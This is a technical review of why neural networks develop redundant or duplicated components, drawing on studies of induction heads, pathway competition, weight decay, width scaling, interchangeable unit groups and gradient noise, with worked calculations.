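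A head start can also come from events during training. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports that impairing one pathway of a two-pathway linear network early in training led the other to learn more of a feature. The effect grew as depth increased from 2 layers to 13.

Reuse is another source of advantage. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studied linear networks with switches that turn pathways on or off for each input, so they can compute nonlinear functions. In one task, there were several input domains and several output domains, and the network had to learn the same mapping between every pair. It could send all pairs through one shared hidden layer or give each pair its own.

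The gradient on a weight adds up over all the pairs of input and output domains that use it, so shared weights learn faster. With 10 input and 10 output domains, and the same weights and error, a hidden layer that serves all 100 pairs learns 100 times as fast as one that serves a single pair. The shared route therefore removes the error before the separate routes have grown. Competition between routes reduces redundancy here, because one route replaces up to 100 copies of the same mapping.

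Shared routes reliably dominated once training covered about 40% of the pairs. The networks then also generalized to unseen pairs, and versions of the task built from MNIST and CIFAR-10 images gave similar results. But the shared solution appeared only when the initial weights were small. With large initial weights, the networks still learned the training pairs but used a different internal representation for each input domain and failed on new pairs. Large initial weights also weakened the race in the three-factor example.

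### Learning several parts at once

The race in the example requires at least three factors, so the number of parts that must work together in a real pathway matters. An attention head has to attend to the right position and copy the right information, and it may also depend on an earlier head. Researchers call this multi-component learning because the loss falls only when several components work well at the same time.

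In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) illustrate it with a model that has to learn three vectors whose product matches a target:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k}\big(a_i^{*}b_j^{*}c_k^{*} - a_i b_j c_k\big)^2$$

The starred vectors are the correct ones. When the researchers fixed two of the three vectors at their correct values, the loss fell smoothly from the start. When they fixed only one, the loss stayed on a plateau before dropping, and when they fixed none, the plateau was longer.

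This is because, near zero, moving all the vectors a distance $\varepsilon$ in the right direction lowers the loss by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^3$ with three vectors and $\varepsilon^2$ with two. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 0.001 compared with 0.01. Progress is slow until the vectors have grown enough to strengthen one another's gradients. In the three-factor race, the stronger pathway takes longer to go from 0.1% to 1% of the target than from 1% to 50%.

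A pathway that leaves the plateau slightly before the others can remove most of the error while the other pathways' parts still get almost no gradient. If real attention heads behave like the three-factor pathways, training should produce one good head and several useless ones.

### Several induction heads without dropout

Singh and colleagues watched induction heads form in transformers with two layers, eight attention heads per layer, and no MLP blocks. Each training sequence showed two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image from the same class as one of the first two. The model had to give the matching label. Because the labels changed at random between sequences, the model couldn't succeed by memorizing each character's label.

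In the solution, a previous-token head in the first layer copies information about each image to the position of the label after it. An induction head in the second layer then attends to the label whose position holds a match for the third image and copies that label to the output.

At first, the model learned only to pick one of the two labels in the sequence, which gave it an accuracy of about 50%. Then the loss dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 99.99%. All eight heads in the second layer had come to attend at least slightly more to the correct label than to the wrong one. Head 3 did so first and most strongly.

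The researchers used no dropout, yet the trained model tolerated ablation. Zeroing the output of any second-layer head except Head 3 barely changed the model's accuracy, and removing Head 3 lowered it by about 1%. (They also report accuracy of around 98% without Head 3, which would make the drop closer to 2%.) When they removed the other seven heads instead, accuracy was also 98%. Head 2 on its own reached 75%.

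Head 3 and the other seven heads can therefore substitute for each other. Removing either group lowers accuracy by about two percentage points at most. Removing both should lower it by about 50, since the first layer alone cannot match the third image with a label and could at best guess between the two labels. This drop would be far larger than the sum of the separate drops, which is the sign of redundancy described earlier.

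Singh and colleagues nevertheless call the heads additive. When they switched heads on one at a time, starting with the strongest, each added head lowered the loss, even when they left out Head 3. This is consistent with parallel copies whose outputs add up, with a margin wide enough to keep accuracy near 100% when one is missing.

The previous-token heads overlapped too. There were three, all in the first layer, and each alone was enough to give at least one of the strongest induction heads better than chance accuracy. The connections between previous-token heads and induction heads were many-to-many. The best combination of one head from each layer reached 90% accuracy in a test that left the information available for copying intact.

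To test whether the model needed so many heads to learn the task, the researchers retrained it with only one working head in the second layer. They tried each of the eight in turn, always from the same initial weights. Every version reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training data, but the sudden drop in the loss came later than with all eight heads. With Head 3 and any one other head, the drop came at close to the same time as in the full model.

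At least on this task, extra heads sped up learning but weren't necessary for the result. The experiment shows that redundancy can arise even on a task that a single head can learn.

### Lottery tickets

Singh and colleagues connect the single-head runs to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2018. According to this hypothesis, a large network contains small subnetworks that could solve the task alone, and the initial weights largely determine which ones can. A larger network contains more subnetworks, so it is more likely to have one that can solve the task, called a "winning ticket."

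Each of the eight attention heads in the second layer learned to solve the task when it was the only head in that layer. Head 3 learned fastest, and it also became the strongest when all eight trained together. Luck at initialization therefore determined the order in which the heads could learn the task more than whether they could learn it.

After the first head, the order in which heads emerged was hard to predict. Head 1 emerged second in the full model, although it was the third slowest when trained alone. Across five sets of initial weights, heads that learned quickly alone tended to become stronger in the full model, but a head's strength correlated more closely with its accuracy on its own. A simple race between independent heads therefore doesn't describe the result well.

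### Why one head did not take over

Singh and colleagues' own analysis makes the outcome more surprising. They held parts of the circuit at their ideal behaviour throughout training, watched how the rest learned, and identified three interacting parts: the first-layer heads, the matching in the induction head, and the copying of the label. This suggests a comparison with the three-factor pathways, where the winning pathway supplied 98% of the output.

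The conflict may come partly from measuring accuracy, which could stay high without Head 3 even if that head supplied 98% of the margin. The loss was higher whenever Head 3 was missing, so it probably supplied the largest share. But several other heads also attended strongly to the correct label, which is hard to explain if they had barely learned anything.

The shared first layer is a better explanation. The three-factor pathways in the example had no parts in common, whereas the induction heads used the same previous-token heads. Suppose the shared part is a single factor $c$ and each induction head adds two factors of its own, so the output is $c(a^2 + b^2)$. The heads' factors then grow at the rates $cae$ and $cbe$. The ratio of $a$ to $b$ stays constant, just as with two-factor pathways, and the shares are again 61% and 39%. The race therefore depends on the number of parts that a pathway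 doesn't share.

Sharing could also explain why more heads learned faster. The gradient on $c$ is $(a^2 + b^2)e$, so both induction heads help train the part they share. As $c$ grows, it strengthens the gradient on both heads. A head that is slow to build the whole circuit alone could therefore emerge early in the full model, as Head 1 did. Singh and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but when they supplied an ideal first layer from the start, the sudden drop in the loss took less than half as long.

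The training method may matter as much. The example used plain gradient descent, while Singh and colleagues used Adam. Adam is a common variant that divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, so a weight with a small gradient can move almost as fast as one with a large gradient. In the extreme case where every factor moves at the same speed, $a$ and $b$ stay 0.02 apart. Two separate three-factor pathways finish at 52% and 48%, so the race between them almost disappears.

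Another possibility is that the later heads learned to correct Head 3's mistakes. Singh and colleagues call this the "residual heads" hypothesis and found mixed evidence for it. If it were right, the other heads should have done unusually well on the 1,553 training sequences that Head 3 got wrong by itself. They tended to do worse, probably because those sequences were harder. Head 5, for example, was right on 56% of them, compared with 65% of all sequences.

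The copying step gave the hypothesis more support. The researchers made each head attend perfectly to the correct label and examined the remaining copying errors. Head 3 made relatively more errors on two of the five labels, while Heads 1 and 5 made almost none on those two. However, Head 3 still got only 58 sequences wrong in this test, and of the other heads, only Head 1 did better on those sequences than overall.

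The task used a loss based on probabilities, which keeps falling slightly as the model becomes more confident, so the loss never reached zero and some gradient always remained. Under plain gradient descent, that gradient alone would not explain why the later heads grew if the heads were separate three-factor pathways. $1/b$ always exceeds $1/a$ by 2.5, so $b$ can never reach 0.4 and the weaker pathway's output can't exceed 0.064, however long training continues. To grow past that limit, the weaker pathway needs errors that the stronger one doesn't fix, a part shared with the stronger one, or a different training method.

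Distinguishing between these explanations would take little compute, since a standard run took Singh and colleagues about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop. Retraining the model with plain gradient descent would test the effect of Adam, and giving each induction head its own previous-token head would test the effect of sharing. Both tests should record each head's contribution to the logits.

### Large steps can bring back the losers

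The theory behind the race between pathways assumes very small training steps. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, showed that larger steps can reverse the result. Their pathways also started with small differences, and one again took over early in training. But when the step size was large enough, the network couldn't settle in that solution, and the work later spread back to the other pathways.

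The reason is the curvature of the loss, which they call sharpness. Near a minimum with curvature $\lambda$, each step of size $\eta$ multiplies the remaining distance by $1 - \eta\lambda$. If $\eta\lambda$ is greater than 2, each step overshoots by more than the distance it was meant to correct, and the weights move away from the minimum. For pathways with $L$ factors and outputs $s_h$, Kim and Lee derive

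$$\lambda = L\sum_h s_h^{\,2-2/L}$$

With two three-factor pathways and a target of 1, the curvature is 3 when one pathway produces the whole output and about 2.38 when each produces half. Step sizes above 0.67 make the one-pathway solution unstable, but the equal split remains stable up to 0.84. Between those values, the network oscillates and shifts more of the output to the weaker pathway until the curvature is low enough for it to settle. With two factors per pathway, the curvature is 2 however the output is divided, so large steps don't push the network towards sharing in this way.

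Kim and Lee saw the same change in small three-layer networks with tanh functions. They also found that if the step size is too large, the dominant pathway can overshoot zero and change sign, which prevents the rebalancing. Deeper pathways can tolerate overshooting over a wider range of step sizes.

In these networks, the sharing develops after one pathway has become dominant. Parallel growth early in training can therefore produce shared work but isn't necessary for it. It is unclear whether the same thing happened to the induction heads, because Adam responds to curvature differently and Singh and colleagues used a small, constant learning rate.

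### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation occurs when a fast pathway removes the error before a slower one can learn from it. Suppose a classifier chooses between two answers and is trained with cross-entropy loss. The size of the gradient on the correct answer's logit is 1 minus the probability the model gives that answer, so it is 0.5 when the model is guessing. Once an easy feature has raised the probability to 0.99, the gradient is 0.01, and a harder feature that would support the same answer learns from a signal 50 times weaker.

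*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for networks that learn a mixture of regression tasks. The size of the gradient from common tasks is at most proportional to the square root of their remaining error. If that error falls to 1% of its former value, the limit falls to 10%. As the error shrinks, the updates for common tasks become too weak to overwrite what the network is slowly learning about rare ones.

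They also trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters and found less interference between tasks in the larger ones. They studied competition between different tasks rather than between copies of one computation, so this is only indirect evidence about redundancy. But it suggests that units left over by a fast solution can learn something else instead of becoming copies of it.

Starvation is also weaker when two solutions fail on different inputs. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, an informal study, combined each MNIST digit with a pattern that had the same label. Either the digit or the pattern was enough to classify the image, but the network learned to use both at comparable rates.

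The study explains this with a calculation. Suppose each of two features identifies 90% of the images with certainty and leaves the network guessing among ten labels on the rest. Using one feature gives a loss of 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.23. If the features fail independently, only 1% of images are hard for both, and using both lowers the loss to 0.023. The second feature therefore keeps receiving a gradient from the images that the first can't classify.

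The resulting redundancy is partial. When the researchers moved the weights in a direction that disabled the pattern circuit but hardly affected the digit circuit, the network's loss rose noticeably, though it stayed about ten times lower than the disabled circuit's loss. Makou and colleagues cite a similar overlap in a large language model. When that model reasons step by step, several pathways write the same answer, but each collects its information from a different part of the text.

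In the informal study, the researchers also tracked a network learning modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. Such networks develop several circuits that each provide some information about the answer. The circuits formed in sequence, but often two or three appeared together or nearly together. If gradient descent found the easiest improvement, then the next easiest, they should have appeared one at a time. The timing is therefore some evidence for parallel growth, although the researchers did not analyze it statistically.

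### How attention heads divide a fixed total

Experiments on small attention models support the claim that growth stops when the combined output suffices. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) trained models with two, three or four heads to fit a line to examples in their input. All of them learned the same prediction method, and the heads that contributed positively had the same combined weight regardless of the number of heads.

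Some of the models with three or four heads also had "dummy" heads, whose output weights shrank to zero, so a spare head didn't always become a copy of another head. The task determined the total that the heads had to supply, but not how many heads supplied it.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a different simplified model, in which redundant heads can do harm. The heads specialize in stages during training, and redundant ones add random variation to the output that persists unless the step that normalizes attention suppresses it. The paper contrasts this with the regression task, where redundant parts eventually do no harm. Averaging over near-copies can lower the loss, as it seems to do across the layers of a language model, but a redundant head that adds only noise raises it. Further training can then lower the loss by shrinking that head, even if removing a useful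 copy would not.

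## Spare width, weight decay and the survival of duplicates

Unlike a redundant part that only adds noise, an exact copy doesn't raise the loss. Suppose two exact copies contribute $s_1$ and $s_2$ to an output. The loss depends only on their sum, so shifting any amount $\delta$ from one to the other changes nothing:

$$L(s_1 + \delta,\; s_2 - \delta) = L(s_1, s_2)$$

Two duplicates that contribute 0.5 each give the same loss as two that contribute 0.9 and 0.1, or 1 and 0, so the gradient of the loss doesn't push training from one split to another.

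This neutrality explains how duplicates survive, but not how they form. Training removes a duplicate only if some other pressure acts on it. Weight decay could provide that pressure by penalizing some arrangements of the weights more than others. Another task could also provide it, if using the duplicate for that task would lower the loss more than keeping it as a copy.

### What weight decay does to copies

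Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Under plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Whether one pathway or several has the smaller penalty depends on how many factors each pathway multiplies together. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from a published study.

Suppose $k$ equal pathways must add up to 1, and each is a product of $d$ equal factors. Each pathway supplies $1/k$, so each factor is $k^{-1/d}$. There are $dk$ factors, and their squares sum to

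$$dk \cdot \left(k^{-1/d}\right)^2 = d\,k^{1-2/d}$$

| Factors per pathway | One pathway | Two pathways | Four pathways | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | spreads the work |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | none |
| 3 | 3 | 3.78 | 4.76 | concentrates the work |

If one three-factor pathway supplies 0.9 and another 0.1, the squares of their factors sum to 3.44, which is less than for an even split but more than for a single pathway. Weight decay therefore keeps pushing the weaker pathway towards zero.

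The calculation assumes that the pathways compute exactly the same thing, share no parts and add their outputs. It also assumes that the penalty applies equally to every factor and is weak enough to leave the total at 1. If the pathways share a part, only their unshared factors count towards $d$.

In a real network, $d$ depends on the type of unit and which of its weights can change. If a unit's incoming weights are fixed and only its outgoing weight can change, $d$ is 1. In an ordinary ReLU unit, both can change, so $d$ is 2 and weight decay neither favours nor discourages duplicates. Llama models use gated units, which multiply two weighted sums of the input before applying an outgoing weight, so $d$ is roughly 3 and weight decay should favour merging duplicates. This prediction is only approximate, because normalization can cancel the effect of changes in weight size, and many language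 models train with a form of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient.

The one-factor case also bears on the duplicated layer with output weights $\tfrac{1}{2}[\theta + b, \theta - b]$, where the loss left $b$ undetermined. The squares of those weights sum to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \lVert b\rVert^2\right)$$

In the earlier example, this is 2.5 for $b = 0$, 5 for $b = \theta$, and 10,002.5 for $b = 100$. Weight decay shrinks $b$ at every step, while the loss holds $\theta$ in place. This produces an even split, in which removing one unit does limited damage.

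Without weight decay, two units with identical activity get the same gradient on their output weights, so $b$ keeps its initial value. If the initial weights are small, the output weight is split almost evenly between the units from the start. If the initial weights are large, $b$ is large, and the units' incoming weights get different gradients, so the copies diverge while there is still error to correct.

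### When other tasks need the capacity

A network that still makes errors can put spare units to better use than copying. In the mixture of regression tasks that Huang and colleagues studied, each feature has a utility, which is the frequency $\pi$ of its task multiplied by the variance $\lambda$ that the feature explains in that task:

$$u = \pi\lambda$$

The best network with $N$ units provably keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility. Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and each task's features explain variance in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. Weighted by each task's share of the data, the common task's features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, while the rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05. The best network with four units therefore learns nothing about the rare task. With a fifth unit, it also learns the rare task's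 best feature instead of the common task's fifth.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether networks could retain a rare task between encounters. They withheld it for many steps, then reintroduced it in a concentrated batch, keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned a little from each batch and lost it before the next, while wide networks retained more and built on it.

These results show that new features can use spare width, but not that they displace duplicates. The theory requires every unit to represent a direction orthogonal to the others, which rules out copies. In an ordinary network, two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights get identical gradients on every batch, so training keeps them identical. Real units differ at least slightly, and a new task can enlarge the difference at a rate that depends on how close the copies are.

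### How redundancy grows with width

Casper and colleagues measured what happens to extra units during training. They trained image classifiers at up to five widths, from a quarter to four times the normal number of units per layer, and small networks on artificial data. Accuracy stayed the same or improved as the networks got wider.

They counted prunable units with the 20% limit on changed labels and linearly redundant units with the 95% variance threshold, both described earlier. They ran the ablation test for prunability three times and kept the highest count. In convolutional layers, this test treated every position in a channel's map as a separate unit, while the redundancy test treated the whole channel as one unit, so the two counts can't be compared directly.

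The counts can be compared by how fast they grow. Casper and colleagues calculated the average factor by which each count increased when the width doubled. A factor of 2 means the count grew at the same rate as the width. They also show that untrained networks with random weights have an expected factor of exactly 2 on both measures, so a higher factor has to come from training.

| Networks | Prunable units | Linearly redundant units |
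|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifiers | 3.15 to 3.86 | 1.79 to 2.20 |
| CIFAR-10, correct or random labels | 1.97 to 2.69 | 2.21 to 2.59 |
| CIFAR-10, various regularizers | 2.70 to 2.93 | 2.17 to 2.39 |
| CIFAR-10, various initial weights | 2.29 to 2.81 | 2.25 to 2.42 |
| Small networks, artificial data | 2.03 to 2.14 | 2.08 to 2.45 |

Growth factors fell below 2 in only two cases: linear redundancy in Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, and prunability in 56-layer residual networks trained on random labels. Small differences in growth factor compound as width increases. Going from a quarter to four times the normal width takes four doublings, which multiply the number of units by 16. Over those doublings, a growth factor of 3.86 would multiply the prunable units by 222, while a factor of 2.2 would multiply the linearly redundant ones by 23.

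The label test can count working units as prunable, and this is more likely in wider networks. Suppose 100 units each add a little to the correct answer. Silencing a random half roughly halves every logit and leaves their order unchanged, so the predicted label stays the same. With four units, a random half is more likely to include the ones that matter most for a particular image. Prunability can therefore grow because more units share the work, as well as because more units are idle.

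The number of units that were not prunable or not linearly redundant also grew with width, but it less than doubled each time the width doubled. Some of the extra units therefore represented new directions.

A network can use extra width without becoming redundant. Casper and colleagues give the example of a label that a network can either read from one input or work out from the parity of several others (whether an odd or even number of them are 1). With three other inputs, the network can use one unit for the direct method or eight for the parity method, one for each pattern of inputs. All eight would be necessary and none would be a copy. Extra width makes redundancy possible and increased it in these experiments, but the increase depends on which solution training finds.

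### What changes the growth, and what does not

The size of the initial weights affected which kind of redundancy developed in a scaled-down AlexNet that Casper and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. Much of the extra width went to prunable units under Glorot initialization, while more of it went to linearly redundant units under He initialization, which sets larger weights. Changing the distribution of the weights from Gaussian to uniform made little difference.

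Larger initial weights don't always produce more linear redundancy. In small networks with 10,000 inputs, the smallest initial weights produced the most. One likely reason is that units whose weights start near zero take their direction mainly from the data, so several can end up pointing the same way. With only 10 inputs, the size of the initial weights hardly mattered.

Both kinds of units also appeared in networks trained on random labels. Every network of at least normal width memorized over 99% of those labels, and the number of linearly redundant units still more than doubled with each doubling of width. Morcos and colleagues had found that networks that memorize are less tolerant of ablation than others of the same size. Memorizing may leave a network with less spare capacity, but added width can produce redundancy even when there is no general rule to learn.

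Dropout, weight decay and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) had only modest effects, alone or together. Networks trained without any of them still developed both kinds of redundancy, so neither kind requires weight decay. The two-factor calculation predicts the small effect of weight decay for ordinary ReLU units, although the experiment didn't test that explanation.

Continued training didn't remove the redundancy either, even with weight decay applied throughout. In 18-layer residual networks on ImageNet, both measures stayed stable after convergence, as the neutrality argument would predict.

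### Averaging over near-copies

The earlier example of averaging across layers assumed that their errors were independent. Suppose instead that $k$ units estimate the same quantity, each with error variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

With $k = 4$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the expected squared error is $0.625\sigma^2$, so averaging removes more than a third of it. Sixteen units would lower it only to $0.53\sigma^2$, and no number of units could lower it below $0.5\sigma^2$. Exact copies have $\rho = 1$, so averaging them does not reduce the error.

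The formula also shows why a useful near-copy can look dispensable. If the remaining units are rescaled to keep the average right, going from four units to three raises the variance by only 7%, from $0.625\sigma^2$ to $0.667\sigma^2$. Removing the unit therefore increases the loss, but an ablation test could easily miss so small an increase.

Gradient descent favours averaging only if the errors that averaging reduces appear in the training loss. A language model that sees each text only once is always predicting new text, so better predictions on new text also lower its training loss. An image classifier that trains repeatedly on the same photographs can fit nearly all of them. Averaging may then improve its accuracy on new photographs, but those provide no gradient.

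In language models, the main evidence for averaging is still the inverse relation between depth and loss in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. About 200 data points from the Chinchilla models give an exponent of −1.2 ± 0.3. In small residual networks trained to imitate much deeper ones, the exponent was near −1 when the deep network's layers had independent random weights. When those layers shared weights, the exponent approached −3 once training had converged. The exponent for language models is closer to −1, the value expected from averaging.

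Direct measurements of the layers are less decisive. The additions that neighbouring layers make to the residual stream correlate only weakly, which is compatible with averaging if most of each addition is error. For example, if each addition consists of a shared part and an independent error three times as long, the cosine similarity between two additions is about 0.1. But the additions would also have low similarity if the layers were doing unrelated jobs. The paper acknowledges that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

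### Interchangeable groups of units

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, looked for near-copies in the last hidden layer of image classifiers. For each subset size, they chose 500 random subsets of the layer's units, set the units outside each subset to zero, and measured accuracy without retraining.

A network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even kept nearly perfect training accuracy with about 50 of its 512 units. A CIFAR-10 network needed about 100 of 512, and a network for CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes, needed about 200 of 1,024. Each layer therefore had room for roughly five to ten groups of units that could each perform the task alone.

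Doimo and colleagues use the term "clones" for groups of neurons that duplicate one another. Bi and colleagues describe the finding as groups of nearly identical neurons, but the duplication is between groups, not between the neurons within a group. The groups have no fixed boundaries, since almost any random subset of neurons can serve as a clone if it is large enough.

Two further measurements support this interpretation. A linear map from one group could reconstruct the whole layer's activity almost perfectly, and the remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated between units. Averaging works well under these conditions. As the networks got wider, the gap between their test error and that of a large ensemble fell roughly as one over the square root of the width. When independent errors are averaged, the typical size of the result shrinks at that rate, but its square shrinks as one over the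 width, so this match is weaker evidence than the direct measurements.

The groups kept improving after the network had stopped making training mistakes. One network trained on CIFAR-10 reached zero training error after about 160 passes through the data. Over the next 20 passes, random groups of 128 and 256 units reached zero training error by themselves, and the full network's test error fell slightly. The cross-entropy loss was still above zero, so gradients could drive this change.

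When Doimo and colleagues trained the same network without weight decay, independent groups didn't form, and a network with a different architecture gave a similar result. None of the groups required dropout. Weight decay had a modest effect in Casper and colleagues' experiments, but those measured linear redundancy. A layer can have many linearly redundant units under the 95% threshold even when the remaining 5% of its variance contains information the task needs. Interchangeable groups must retain that information too. Weight decay may therefore be necessary for complete groups in these networks but not for linear redundancy.

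Interchangeable groups also did not form on ImageNet, even in a 50-layer residual network with 8,192 units in its last hidden layer. The network still misclassified about 8% of its training images, and half of the layer's units couldn't reconstruct the rest as well as small groups could on the easier tasks. This fits the idea that unsolved parts of a task use up spare width, although ImageNet also differs from the other datasets in ways besides difficulty.

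### Language models and larger training sets

Large language models never predict their training text perfectly, so the ImageNet result suggests that complete interchangeable groups should be rare in them. *Supernodes and Halos* (2026) found that in OLMo-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, removing random MLP units did far more damage than removing units chosen by their estimated effect on the loss, at every level tested from 20% to 70% of units removed. The model therefore has spare units, but a random subset can't replace the whole layer as it could in the CIFAR classifiers.

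Smaller groups within a language model can still overlap. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) studied six units that help a model use "an" before a vowel. The researchers ablated most other MLP units in the same six layers and tested all 64 combinations of the six. Removing any one of them left the divergence in the model's predictions between 0.06 and 0.07, where 0 would mean identical predictions. Even the strongest unit was replaceable, but the units contributed unequally, so they are closer to near-copies than exact copies.

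Experiments that vary width directly suggest that extra units add mostly minor directions. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, trained Llama-style models with 70 to 250 million parameters and eight MLP widths. They measured the variance $\lambda_i$ along each principal component of the MLP activations and compared two ways of counting dimensions:

$$R_{\text{hard}} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}, \qquad R_{\text{soft}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

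The hard rank mainly counts dominant directions, while the soft rank gives more weight to minor ones. Suppose one direction has half the variance and 100 others share the other half equally. The hard rank is about 4 and the soft rank is 20. If 200 directions share that half instead, the hard rank hardly changes, but the soft rank rises to 28.

In the trained models, doubling the MLP width multiplied the soft rank by about 1.8 to 2.1 but the hard rank by only 1.3 to 1.5. The hard-rank trend was noisy, especially in the smallest and largest models. The number of dominant directions therefore grew more slowly than width, but the other directions aren't necessarily redundant, since a low-variance direction may carry information about rare inputs.

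These studies don't show whether more training data reduces redundancy. It plausibly could, because a model could use its spare capacity to learn the additional rare patterns in a larger dataset. A brief literature search found no direct comparison of redundant units in language models trained on different amounts of text.

Quantization, which rounds weights to a few bits to save memory, provides indirect evidence about redundancy. If several units do the same job, their rounding errors should partly average out. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reported that models trained on more text lose more performance when quantized, as one would expect if they had less redundancy.

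Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, attribute much of that pattern to the learning rate. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, quantization damage rose early in training, stayed fairly constant over trillions of tokens while the learning rate was constant, and then increased sharply when the learning rate fell near the end. In controlled runs with a 160-million-parameter model, they lowered the learning rate after different amounts of training, from 12 to 100 billion tokens, and the final damage was similar each time.

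More training text therefore doesn't necessarily make a model more sensitive to quantization. Lower learning rates may produce weights that need more precision without changing how many units perform the same function, so the damage from quantization is a poor measure of redundancy.

Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) gives another indirect sign. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower after instruction tuning than one trained on 2.3 trillion. The model with more training may have had less spare capacity, or its existing abilities may have been easier to disrupt. A more direct test of the redundancy explanation would be to ablate equal shares of units in models trained on different amounts of text, with the learning rate lowered in the same way.

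## Whether gradient noise creates or removes duplicates

Since exact duplicates leave the loss unchanged, even a weak influence on training can determine how many remain. Gradient noise from training on small batches could raise or lower that number. It might favour networks that spread work over several pathways, because accidental damage to one pathway would raise the loss less. It might also erase the small differences between similar units, or shrink weakly used units to nothing, leaving fewer distinct parts.

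### How batch size and learning rate set the noise

Suppose the gradient on one weight varies between training examples with variance $s^2$. Averaging over $B$ independent examples reduces the variance to $s^2/B$. Each update multiplies the gradient by the learning rate $\eta$, so the random part of the update has variance $\eta^2 s^2/B$. Small steps need more updates to cover the same distance, in proportion to $1/\eta$, and the variance that builds up along the way is proportional to

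$$\frac{1}{\eta}\cdot\frac{\eta^2 s^2}{B} = \frac{\eta}{B}\,s^2$$

Doubling the learning rate therefore adds as much noise as halving the batch size, and multiplying both by the same number leaves the noise unchanged. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, also use the ratio of learning rate to batch size when they approximate training as a smooth path with random fluctuations.

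The noise also depends on the weights' values. If a network fits every example exactly, each example's gradient is zero under a squared loss, so every batch's gradient is also zero and the noise disappears. Language models don't reach this point, because the same text can continue in several ways.

### Natural dropout

McGrath and colleagues conjecture that accidental breakages, which they call "natural dropout", make networks tolerant of damage. They list the idea among their open questions and give no data on how often such breakages happen.

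Damage to a component can affect training only through the gradients that follow it, because gradient descent does not directly select for robustness. When an update damages a component, the error rises, and every other part that could reduce the error gets a larger gradient. Those parts grow while the damaged one recovers, and the computation may end up divided among them all. The same process could train a dormant backup if the damage is severe enough to activate it.

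The strength of this pressure depends on the fraction of time that components are broken. If a component breaks once in 10,000 steps and takes 100 steps to recover, it is broken 1% of the time. By the formula for dropout, a second copy then lowers the expected loss by about 0.005, compared with 0.056 at a dropout rate of 10%. If the component recovers in a single step, the second copy lowers the expected loss by only 0.00005.

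Researchers could measure the frequency directly by saving a network before and after an update, putting one component's new weights into the old network, and recording how much the loss rises. If single updates almost never do much harm in this test, natural dropout can't explain much self-repair.

Noise could also work in a milder way, by constantly jittering all the weights. If each weight moves by an independent random amount with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected loss is approximately

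$$\mathbb{E}[L(w+\varepsilon)] \approx L(w) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its trace, $\mathrm{tr}\,H$, is the sum of the curvatures along the individual weights. The first-order terms cancel because the jitter is as often positive as negative. The average gradient at the jittered weights is the gradient of this expected loss, so gradient descent could move towards less fragile solutions without comparing networks.

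The equal pathways from the weight decay calculation show what this would mean for redundancy, although this extension to noise is also an illustration and not a published result. As before, $k$ pathways of $d$ factors each add up to exactly 1, so each factor is $k^{-1/d}$. The loss is $\tfrac12(1-f)^2$, with $f$ the total output. At an exact fit, the curvature along each weight is the square of the slope of $f$ along that weight, and that slope is the product of the other $d-1$ factors in the pathway. Adding up the squares for all $dk$ factors gives

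$$\mathrm{tr}\,H = dk\left(k^{-(d-1)/d}\right)^2 = d\,k^{2/d-1}$$

| Factors per pathway | One pathway | Two pathways | Four pathways | Effect of independent jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | favours one pathway |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | none |
| 3 | 3 | 2.38 | 1.89 | favours several |

With one factor per pathway, each extra copy adds another weight that the noise can disturb. With three factors, splitting the computation among copies makes each factor smaller, and the output becomes much less sensitive to each one. The values 3 and 2.38 are also the curvatures that Kim and Lee derived for large training steps, because this loss curves in only one direction at an exact fit.

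Weight decay has the opposite effect to the jitter on pathways with one or three factors. If weight decay adds $c/2$ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, splitting the work between two pathways with three factors each gives a lower total loss than using one only when $\sigma^2$ is more than about $1.26c$. The jitter does little for a pathway that has almost died out, because its push on the pathway's factors shrinks with their square, so it can even out an existing division of work more easily than it can create one.

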